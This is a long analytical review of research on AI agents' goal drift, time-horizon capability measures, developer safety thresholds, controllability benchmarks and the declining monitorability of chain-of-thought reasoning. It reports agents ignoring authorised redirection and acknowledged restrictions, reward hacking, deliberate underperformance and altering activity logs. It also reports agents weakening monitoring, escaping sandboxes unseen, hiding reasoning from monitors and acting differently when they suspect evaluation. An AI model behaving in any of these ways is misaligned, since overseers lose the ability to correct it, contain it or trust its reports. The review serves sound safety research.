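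*Inherited Goal Drift* tested newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Under the original kind of pressure, with clear instructions, they showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But many drifted when they took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini continued in the wrong direction. Several others identified the right goal but didn't fully return to it. In the hardest version, which combined a change of goal with a long history from GPT-4o mini, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps. The others typically bought the right shares with new money but didn't sell the wrong ones they already held.

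This kind of weakness matters because agents increasingly continue one another's work. Being good at following instructions in general doesn't seem to prevent it. Qwen3 was among the better models at following the developer's instructions when a user contradicted them, yet it readily inherited drift. Gemini usually followed the user in that test but resisted drift better in several other tests.

Some models also persisted too long with a goal. The researchers let each model pursue profits for 15 steps, then rewrote its original instructions to call for lower emissions. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, as did Claude in most runs when it reasoned first. The paper counts failure to switch as drift because the agent is no longer following its instructions, but for someone trying to redirect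 the agent, the problem is that it keeps pursuing its old goal.

### Why long tasks still go wrong

Models can now complete much longer tasks than they could in 2025, which requires some persistence, but they still fail more often as tasks get longer. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) measured how often agents succeeded as tasks were made longer. On tasks where the agent acts in a physical or simulated space, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate fell from 96 per cent on the shortest version to 4 per cent on the longest, and the rate for models in the GPT-5 family fell from 93 to 7 per cent.

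Such results don't show that the agents' goals had changed. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, distinguishes agents whose actions become less accurate from agents whose objective silently shifts. One possible cause of a shift is context compaction, in which an agent's software summarises the earlier part of a long task to save space. If the summary of the office agent's first month left out the rule against using a certain supplier, the agent might break the rule without deciding to.

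An agent may also pursue the right goal but stop too soon. *Push Your Agent* (2026) tests whether agents keep working until they have verifiably completed a specified number of items, and finds that even strong commercial agents struggle when that number is high. Agents can also fail while still working. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) gave 15 leading models 77 long computer tasks. In many runs, the agent kept making progress but couldn't turn a partial solution into a complete one, and a large share of the total cost came from the last hour of failed runs.

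*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs by teams of agents, using an AI model to read the record of each run. The original mistake typically came about 18 per cent of the way through. In 72 per cent of the runs, evidence contradicting the mistake appeared in the record before the run failed, but in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on this evidence. In another set of records, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

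That agent kept the same goal throughout but failed to achieve it because it never checked a false belief. For Soares's argument about long tasks, an agent must also notice setbacks and find ways around them. Wang and colleagues looked only at failures, so their figures don't show how often agents recover. But the figures do suggest that better checking could make agents much more effective without changing how firmly the agents hold their goals.

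Researchers still disagree about how to score coherence. A good agent has to change its intermediate goals as circumstances change, and *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds no general criterion for distinguishing this from drift. Most of the experiments also make agents choose between two simple, opposed goals. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* instead uses realistic programming tasks and measures how often agents break their explicit instructions over time, with and without pressure to do so.

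A low drift score doesn't always mean that an agent behaved well. In a second setting from *Inherited Goal Drift*, agents ordered the queue in a simulated emergency room and had instructions to put insured patients first. Patients in critical condition had a one-in-five chance of dying at each step they waited. Most of the newer models kept putting insured patients first and so got low drift scores, while a person who started treating the sickest patients first would have got a high one.

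Persistence is therefore only as desirable as the goal. For safety, developers would want an agent that keeps its goal despite pressure from a stranger or a misleading history, but gives it up when someone with the authority to change it does so. GPT-5.1 came closest to this in the stock-market tests, where both goals were harmless and the agent had nothing to gain by refusing the change.

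## How capability is measured and how much safety rests on its limits

An agent that persists with a harmful goal can do little damage if it isn't capable enough to carry out its plans. Much of the current case for trusting AI models depends on their limited capability, so it matters how well evaluators can measure what models can do and how quickly those measurements go out of date.

### Measuring capability by the length of a task

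METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the best-known measure, the 50 per cent time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first pays people with about five years' experience, on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. The model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its success rates. METR (2026) gives the formula, which we can rewrite as

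$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\big(\beta(\log h-\log t)\big)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At $t=h$ the probability is one half. A model with a horizon of 8 hours and a $\beta$ of 1 should succeed at 80 per cent of two-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 32-hour ones.

The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, a tenfold increase every year. Public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In coding and optimisation, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

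These figures are much less precise than they look, because long tasks are scarce and expensive to time. METR's January 2026 suite had 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on the whole suite but only about 7 without the publicly available tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the confidence interval for the model's horizon as 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that interval covers more than a year of progress.

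The 50 per cent point also does not show how unreliable a model may be. Opus 4.6 could succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks up to a little over an hour long.

### Why a score may be too low

A model may be capable of more than its score suggests because the testers didn't draw out its full ability. The result depends partly on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model scored 99.9 per cent on this reasoning benchmark with the company's own harness and 62.7 per cent with a neutral one. The neutral score is better for comparing models, but the higher score is usually more relevant for judging danger, since anyone with a good harness can use the extra capability. The exception is when the harness contains help specific to the test, which wouldn't carry over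 to other tasks.

A model may also deliberately underperform on a test. When METR tested GPT-5, it had another AI review the model's reasoning for signs of this. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review helped establish that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and it also uncovered many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a list of questions gave METR more confidence that the results weren't misleading. The first check works only while people can read models' reasoning, and the second relies on the developer's answers. A model can also underperform without any plan to deceive, as several did in Everitt and colleagues' block-building tasks.

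### Why a score may be too high

METR's tasks are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas ordinary work is messier. METR has found that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. It now includes some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff didn't consider any of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

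Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a similar gap when it gave six recent models tasks from its own work. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent against that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models tended to stick with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent could fall well short of this demanding standard and still be very good at something narrower, such as breaking into computers.

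An agent can also score well on a benchmark without using the ability the benchmark is supposed to test. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, say that a score supports a claim about capability only if the agent needed that capability to succeed. In one task they examined, the agent had to produce a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order. It got full marks for submitting an optimal 60-comparison design that was already public, and showed no sign of having searched for a design itself.

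Shao and colleagues measure the resulting inflation as

$$G=S_{\text{exploit}}-S_{\text{intended}},$$

the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. An agent that scores 1.0 by copying and 0.3 by its own efforts has a gap of 0.7. In the cases where they could make such a comparison, the gap was between 0.45 and 1.00. They audited 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks, and found exposed shortcuts and reward hacking in about two-thirds of the runs on one benchmark and two-thirds of the tasks on another. The large gaps apply to runs that used a shortcut, so we can't subtract them from a model's average score. METR looks for this problem in its own tests by flagging suspicious runs, which several people then review and rescore.

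An inflated score may also be a warning sign for loss of control, depending on how the agent got it. An agent that finds the grader's hidden files and edits them has shown some skill at getting around restrictions and a tendency to use it, whereas copying a published design shows only that the agent knows the literature.

### Whether a long horizon shows goal persistence

A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 27 hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, so METR rejects reading the figure as how long an agent can pursue a goal.

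An agent with a long time horizon does show some persistence. METR's typical long task is something like debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new fault, and finishing it takes the kind of persistence that Soares calls wanting something. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

But an agent may have a short horizon because it lacks skill rather than persistence. METR's results for GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, suggest that skill mattered more. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in every attempt at about a third and failed in every attempt at another third. If it had mostly failed by losing track of its goal at random moments, we would expect middling success rates on nearly all of these tasks. The results fit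 better with a model that can do some kinds of work and not others.

Lassiter and Bent treat goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence (consistency of memory, context and intent over time) as separate dimensions of agency, each with its own tests. A time horizon combines both with skill. A long horizon is good evidence that a model can persist, but much weaker evidence that it tends to. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so they provide little evidence about whether an agent would keep its goal when someone argued against it or told it to stop. An agent with a very long horizon might drop its goal as soon as the task ended.

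### From capability to thresholds

AI companies use capability tests to decide when they need stronger precautions. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework defines "high" and "critical" levels of capability in areas such as cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of Astra's development in August after the model crossed the critical level for cybersecurity. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" and also covers whether a model could reason about its situation and act stealthily enough to undermine human control.

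Anthropic's threshold for AI research is unusual because it concerns the pace of progress more than any one model's abilities. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company crosses it when capabilities are advancing, or about to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause of the speedup.

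Anthropic has said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. She relies on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that progress over the previous year had been about twice as fast as in the year before. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

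None of these thresholds concerns propensity, or what a model tends to do. Even Google DeepMind's is based on whether a model could undermine control, not whether it would. The companies do test propensity. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI published this result in a product announcement, and its framework sets no level of this behaviour at which development must stop.

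One good reason to base thresholds on capability is that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Developers report scores on alignment tests, but training may have just taught their models to do well on those tests. A capability threshold avoids the problem by assuming that a sufficiently able model might be dangerous whatever its tendencies appear to be.

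This is cautious only if crossing the threshold leads to action. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays Nathan Calvin's criticism that the third version of Anthropic's policy abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defends the change as necessary flexibility. Flexibility may be sensible when a threshold turns out to be badly drawn, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to predict from the threshold what the company will do.

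### A safety argument that depends on inability

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk from misaligned actions by the company's models as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as of 15 July, raises the rating to low. Anthropic argues that its models probably don't have "strong covert capabilities", that severe hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from most other kinds of misalignment.

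METR gave much more weight to the first of these layers than to the others. In their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They base this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on alignment training or safeguards. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and aren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe their review as relatively lightweight because it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing.

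If METR is right, the argument for safety will hold only for a limited time. METR published its review 14 weeks after the date the report covers. On the November trend, the time horizon of the best models would have grown by about 85 per cent in those weeks. If causing a catastrophe took an agent the equivalent of a month's skilled work, or about 170 hours, models starting from 27 hours would reach a 50 per cent horizon of that length in less than ten months on the same trend.

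Fifty per cent is not an obvious place to draw the line either. On the curve with a $\beta$ of 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon already has about a 14 per cent chance of completing a 170-hour task. That success rate would be poor for an employee but alarming for an agent trying to escape control, especially if many copies could try and nobody noticed the failures. METR has few tasks of these lengths, so these extrapolated figures illustrate the problem but don't forecast when it will arrive.

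Time horizons may also exaggerate how close the danger is. Taking control from people would probably require judgement, where METR and Epoch found the largest gaps, and opponents who respond to the agent's moves would make the task much harder than debugging. But a developer arguing from inability has to identify an ability that the agent would need and still lacks, and general weakness on open-ended work is too vague for that. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own argument that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. A developer could stop well short of the level it considers dangerous and test again before each large increase in capability, but with doubling times this short, even a twofold measurement error would use up nearly four months of the margin.

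Once models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe, developers will have to rely on the models' own tendencies and on people's ability to catch and stop them, both of which METR found less convincing.

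## Whether more capable agents are harder to control

Watching an agent behave well doesn't show whether it would yield to a stop signal, because it may never have had to choose between a signal and its task. Researchers therefore have to test control while the agent is running. Li and colleagues' definition requires an agent to yield when authorised people interrupt, override, redirect or constrain it, and to work normally otherwise. Control also has to last, so an office agent isn't under control if it stops when the manager presses the button but finishes the order another way ten minutes later.

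### What the controllability benchmark measures

Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 900 tasks, 150 in each of six risk categories. Each task has an objective, a restriction, a behaviour that the restriction forbids, and a criterion for judging the result. An agent fails if it makes material progress towards the forbidden behaviour.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, failed 63 per cent of the tasks when running on GPT-5.2. Adding publicly available safety instructions reduced the failure rate to 58 per cent, and a system that automatically chose such instructions reduced it to 59 per cent. In the worst category, gathering information about internal systems, the rate never fell below 90 per cent. Agents often acknowledged a restriction and then carried on towards the forbidden result.

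The safeguards may have helped even less than these figures suggest. If we treat the runs as independent, the sampling error on a rate of 0.63 is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.63\times0.37}{900}}\approx 0.016,$$

so the difference between 0.58 and 0.59 means nothing, and the drop from 0.63 to 0.58 is only about twice the sampling error of the difference. The unprotected agent also had 15 minutes per session and up to eight retries, while the protected ones had ten minutes and five retries. Having less time could by itself have prevented some failures.

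A more serious problem is that the tasks mostly seem to measure whether an agent refuses harmful requests. The judge, another language model, labels each run as harmful or not and gives it a risk score, but doesn't separately record whether the agent obeyed a control signal. None of the examples printed in the paper contains a stop signal. An agent can pass by refusing at the outset or by being unable to carry out the request. Teaching models to refuse harmful requests is already a large part of alignment training, so the benchmark provides little support for Li and colleagues' claim that controllability is a separate property, though the claim could still be true. The 0.63 is weak evidence about whether anyone could have stopped this agent, although it is decent evidence that the agent was easy to misuse.

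The benchmark also leaves out ordinary usefulness, although the definition requires it. An agent that refused every request would have a perfect failure rate of 0. A test closer to the definition would use harmless tasks and compare runs with and without a signal. If $y$ is the probability that the agent stops when it gets the signal, and $s$ the probability that it stops anyway, the effect of the signal is

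$$y-s.$$

An office agent that stops 95 per cent of the time when told to, and abandons 5 per cent of its jobs for no reason, scores 0.90. An agent that always stops, whether or not it is told to, scores 0, as does one that never stops. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested halts during harmless tasks and found that compliance varied widely between models, while enforcement from outside the agent always worked.

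### How much a correction changes

Many corrections don't ask an agent to stop, only to do something differently. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a way to measure how well such corrections work on military agents. The correction impact ratio is

$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{\Delta B_{\text{actual}}}{\Delta B_{\text{intended}}},$$

where $\Delta B$ is the size of a change in behaviour. A ratio of 1 means the correction had its full effect. A ratio near 0 means the agent accepted the correction in form but carried on much as before. Sahoo thinks capable planners are especially prone to this. A drone that follows fixed waypoints has no way to do it, whereas an agent that replans can fit a correction into the strategy it already had. To be certified for use, an agent would need a ratio of at least 0.9 for large corrections, such as aborting a mission, and 0.6 for moderate ones.

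In Sahoo's worked example, an adversary feeds false data to a group of surveillance drones, and their commander orders them to ignore the target the data suggests. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time away from the target. Since the commander wanted all of it moved, the ratio is 0.4, which is below the threshold. Sahoo's overall score is the lowest of this measure and five others, including how far the agent's beliefs differ from its commander's. If this score falls below 0.4, software outside the agent restricts the tools it can use.

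The main weakness of the ratio is that it ignores direction. Suppose the office manager tells her agent to cut the weekly paper order from ten boxes to six, and it orders fourteen. The intended change and the actual change are both four boxes, so the ratio is 1. One could fix this by treating the changes as vectors and measuring how far the agent moved in the direction it was supposed to go:

$$\frac{\Delta B_{\text{actual}}\cdot\Delta B_{\text{intended}}}{|\Delta B_{\text{intended}}|^2}.$$

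The agent that ordered fourteen boxes would then score −1. Overreaction would still go unpenalised, because an agent that cancelled the paper order would score 2.5, and anything above the target counts as perfect in Sahoo's overall score.

The ratio also depends on how we describe behaviour, and there is no standard scale. Measured by sensor time, the drone followed 40 per cent of its order. But if the commander wanted to keep the drones' interest in the target secret, a drone that still watches it 60 per cent of the time may not have followed the order at all. Sahoo acknowledges that the measures need calibrating. The scenario is invented, and Sahoo tested no real system. Comparing an agent's actions with its instructions is still a good idea, because it would catch agents like those in Li and colleagues' tests that acknowledged a restriction and then ignored it.

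### Why capability might weaken control

No one has yet used either measure to compare weaker agents with stronger ones. Greater capability might weaken control by giving an agent more ways to resist, giving it more incentive to resist, or making its reasoning less visible to its overseers. The evidence is currently strongest for less visible reasoning, reasonably good for more ways to resist, and thin for more incentive to resist.

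#### More means to resist

The best evidence about means comes from tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2026. The researchers told models to escape simulated sandboxes (environments that limit what a model can reach and do) while a monitor reviewed their actions but not their reasoning. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without triggering an alert in 45 per cent of the runs in which it tried. The rate was below 15 per cent for earlier models and 32 per cent for another recent model, which AISI did not identify.

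These percentages leave out refusals, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 per cent of its runs across the tests. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in only about 16 per cent of all runs there ($0.36\times0.45$). This lower figure is more relevant only if we can count on the model to keep refusing. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, so the tests show that recent models are much better at getting past weak barriers, but not that they can get past strong ones. The tests also can't show that a model would try to escape on its own initiative, because the researchers told it to escape.

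#### More reason to resist

Several theories predict that more capable agents will have more reason to resist control. In the off-switch game, for example, a better-informed agent has less reason to defer to people. There is little direct evidence that this is happening. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more averse to having their strongest preferences reversed, but they asked the models about imaginary futures.

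Incidents with real agents are hard to interpret. AISI once misconfigured a cybersecurity test, making it impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. The incident shows that a model can push through a boundary to complete a task, but the model need not have objected to being controlled, since the boundary was in the way of a good score.

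OpenAI has reported behaviour closer to resistance. According to 凤凰网, agents running on GPT-6 Astra tried to alter records of their own activity and weaken the monitoring of internal work, although their written reasoning remained transparent in these cases. Yet in OpenAI's test of whether models exceed their authorised targets, Astra never did so, while an earlier model did about half the time. These results don't show that agents become steadily harder or easier to control as they become more capable.

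An agent can also gain a reason to resist without any change in what it wants. Carlsmith's employee would start to steal once her chance of success rose above 75 per cent, even though her motives were the same as before. If agents are like her, becoming more able to resist also gives them more reason to do so, and good behaviour in a weaker model is weaker evidence that a stronger model with the same values will behave well.

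#### Less visible reasoning

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. Monitorability is only one part of control, but the other parts depend on it. Even with a stop button that always works, if monitors notice 90 per cent of harmful actions in time, one in ten gets through. If they notice only half, five times as many get through.

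Researchers thought this kind of monitoring might not last. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that readable reasoning could depend on how developers were then training their models, and that more reinforcement learning might move the reasoning away from ordinary language. Rewarding a model for good-looking answers might also shape its reasoning, because the same parts of the network can produce both. In March 2026, models still had little control over what appeared in their reasoning, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated this as reassuring. Two months later, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might deteriorate.

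AISI's December results suggest that this is now happening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". One of these is models' need to write their reasoning down. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, 凤凰网 reports. Earlier models in the tests managed at most about six minutes' worth. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI's results don't show how often models do this in ordinary use without being asked.

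Models may also behave differently when they suspect someone is watching. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was present. Sahoo proposes sending agents small, harmless corrections during a mission to check that they still respond. Sahoo requires these to look exactly like routine orders, because an agent that could recognise them might obey only the checks. This will be harder to achieve with agents that are good at noticing tests.

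An OpenAI study from November helps to explain why reasoning is becoming less visible. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, looked at the same two abilities: reasoning without writing it down, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. They found that the first improves as a model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

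$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and $N$ is the number of tokens. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives it one in six has a perplexity of 6.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, teaches a model to predict text and so lowers its perplexity. If lower perplexity does go with better unwritten reasoning, ordinary progress will make models better at unwritten reasoning even if no developer wants that. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the pseudonymous writer draganover collects further evidence for this relationship and asks all the leading companies to publish their figures. Pachocki and colleagues also found that some architectural changes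 improve unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over written reasoning.

They describe both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its working, and its actions alone can reveal a lot to monitors. But they conclude that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors. This reason is therefore better supported than the other two, since three organisations with different models and methods have reported the same trend and there is a plausible explanation for it.

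The trend may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought $C$ is informative about its output $Y$. They use mutual information, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces our uncertainty about the output:

$$I(C;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid C).$$

Here $H$ is uncertainty in bits. If a model is equally likely to answer yes or no, a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty. Reasoning that always lets the reader predict the answer with 90 per cent confidence leaves about 0.47 bits, so it provides about 0.53 bits of information. The method doesn't involve training against a monitor, which could teach the model to fool the monitor. Bakker and Anwar tried the method on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in every case.

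This is encouraging, but an agent's reasoning can predict its actions without revealing its motives. An office agent might write "I will order from supplier B" before every order from supplier B, but never mention that it is trying to use up the budget, which is what the manager most needs to know.

AISI thinks monitoring is still useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. Taking control from people would probably require a lot of reasoning, so monitors may stay somewhat useful against the worst outcomes for longer than against small violations. But that advantage will shrink if the amount of silent reasoning that models can do keeps growing.

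### Whether capable agents are easier to direct

There is also evidence that more capable models are easier to control in some ways, because they understand instructions better. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 165 tasks on simulated websites and interrupted them about 60 per cent of the way through to change the request. When the change added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55 per cent of the tasks, compared with 44 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and 38 per cent for Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three. When the change corrected a mistake in the original request, most models almost never succeeded without receiving the correction, so their successes after receiving it show that they had taken it in.

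These scores also reflect skill at using websites. We can partly allow for this by comparing them with runs in which the agents never received the added requirement but sometimes met it by luck. Opus still leads on this measure, but Sonnet and Haiku are almost level. The new instruction raised the success rate by about 42 percentage points for Opus, 31 for Sonnet and 30 for Haiku.

A better comparison would give each agent the full request from the start. If Opus then completed 60 per cent of the tasks and Haiku 41 per cent, interruptions would reduce each agent's successes by about a twelfth or less, and Opus would be no easier to redirect than Haiku. In any case, these interruptions helped the agents complete their tasks. An agent may readily accept a better description of its goal but be less willing to give the goal up.

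*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) tested five families of models by cutting their reasoning short or changing the problem partway through. Models that did well under ordinary conditions didn't necessarily handle these interruptions well, and the researchers concluded that interruptibility is a distinct capability that needs its own tests. Developers could presumably train models to be better at it.

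Developers have already made progress with another form of control, the safeguards that limit what users can get a model to do. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. Every system they tested was still vulnerable. The improvement probably came more from developers' work on safeguards than from capability itself, but it shows that control can improve while models become more capable.

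A model can therefore become better behaved and harder to monitor at the same time. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) also raises this possibility. Suppose an older agent does something harmful in 1 per cent of 10,000 tasks, and monitors catch 90 per cent of these cases, leaving ten undetected. If its successor does something harmful in only 0.2 per cent of tasks, but monitors catch only half of the cases, ten still go undetected.

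This calculation assumes that harmful cases are accidents, equally likely no matter where the monitors are looking. An agent that meant to cause harm would wait for tasks where the monitors were likely to miss it, and developers would then overestimate both how well it behaved and how much their monitors caught. After agents broke out of test environments and reached real systems in the summer of 2026, companies quickly strengthened their barriers. But *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that companies' ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what the agents can do. People can't easily make up the difference by watching more closely. In an analysis of one incident, which Mills cites, a researcher pointed out that agents produce too much activity for people to realistically monitor without more AI.
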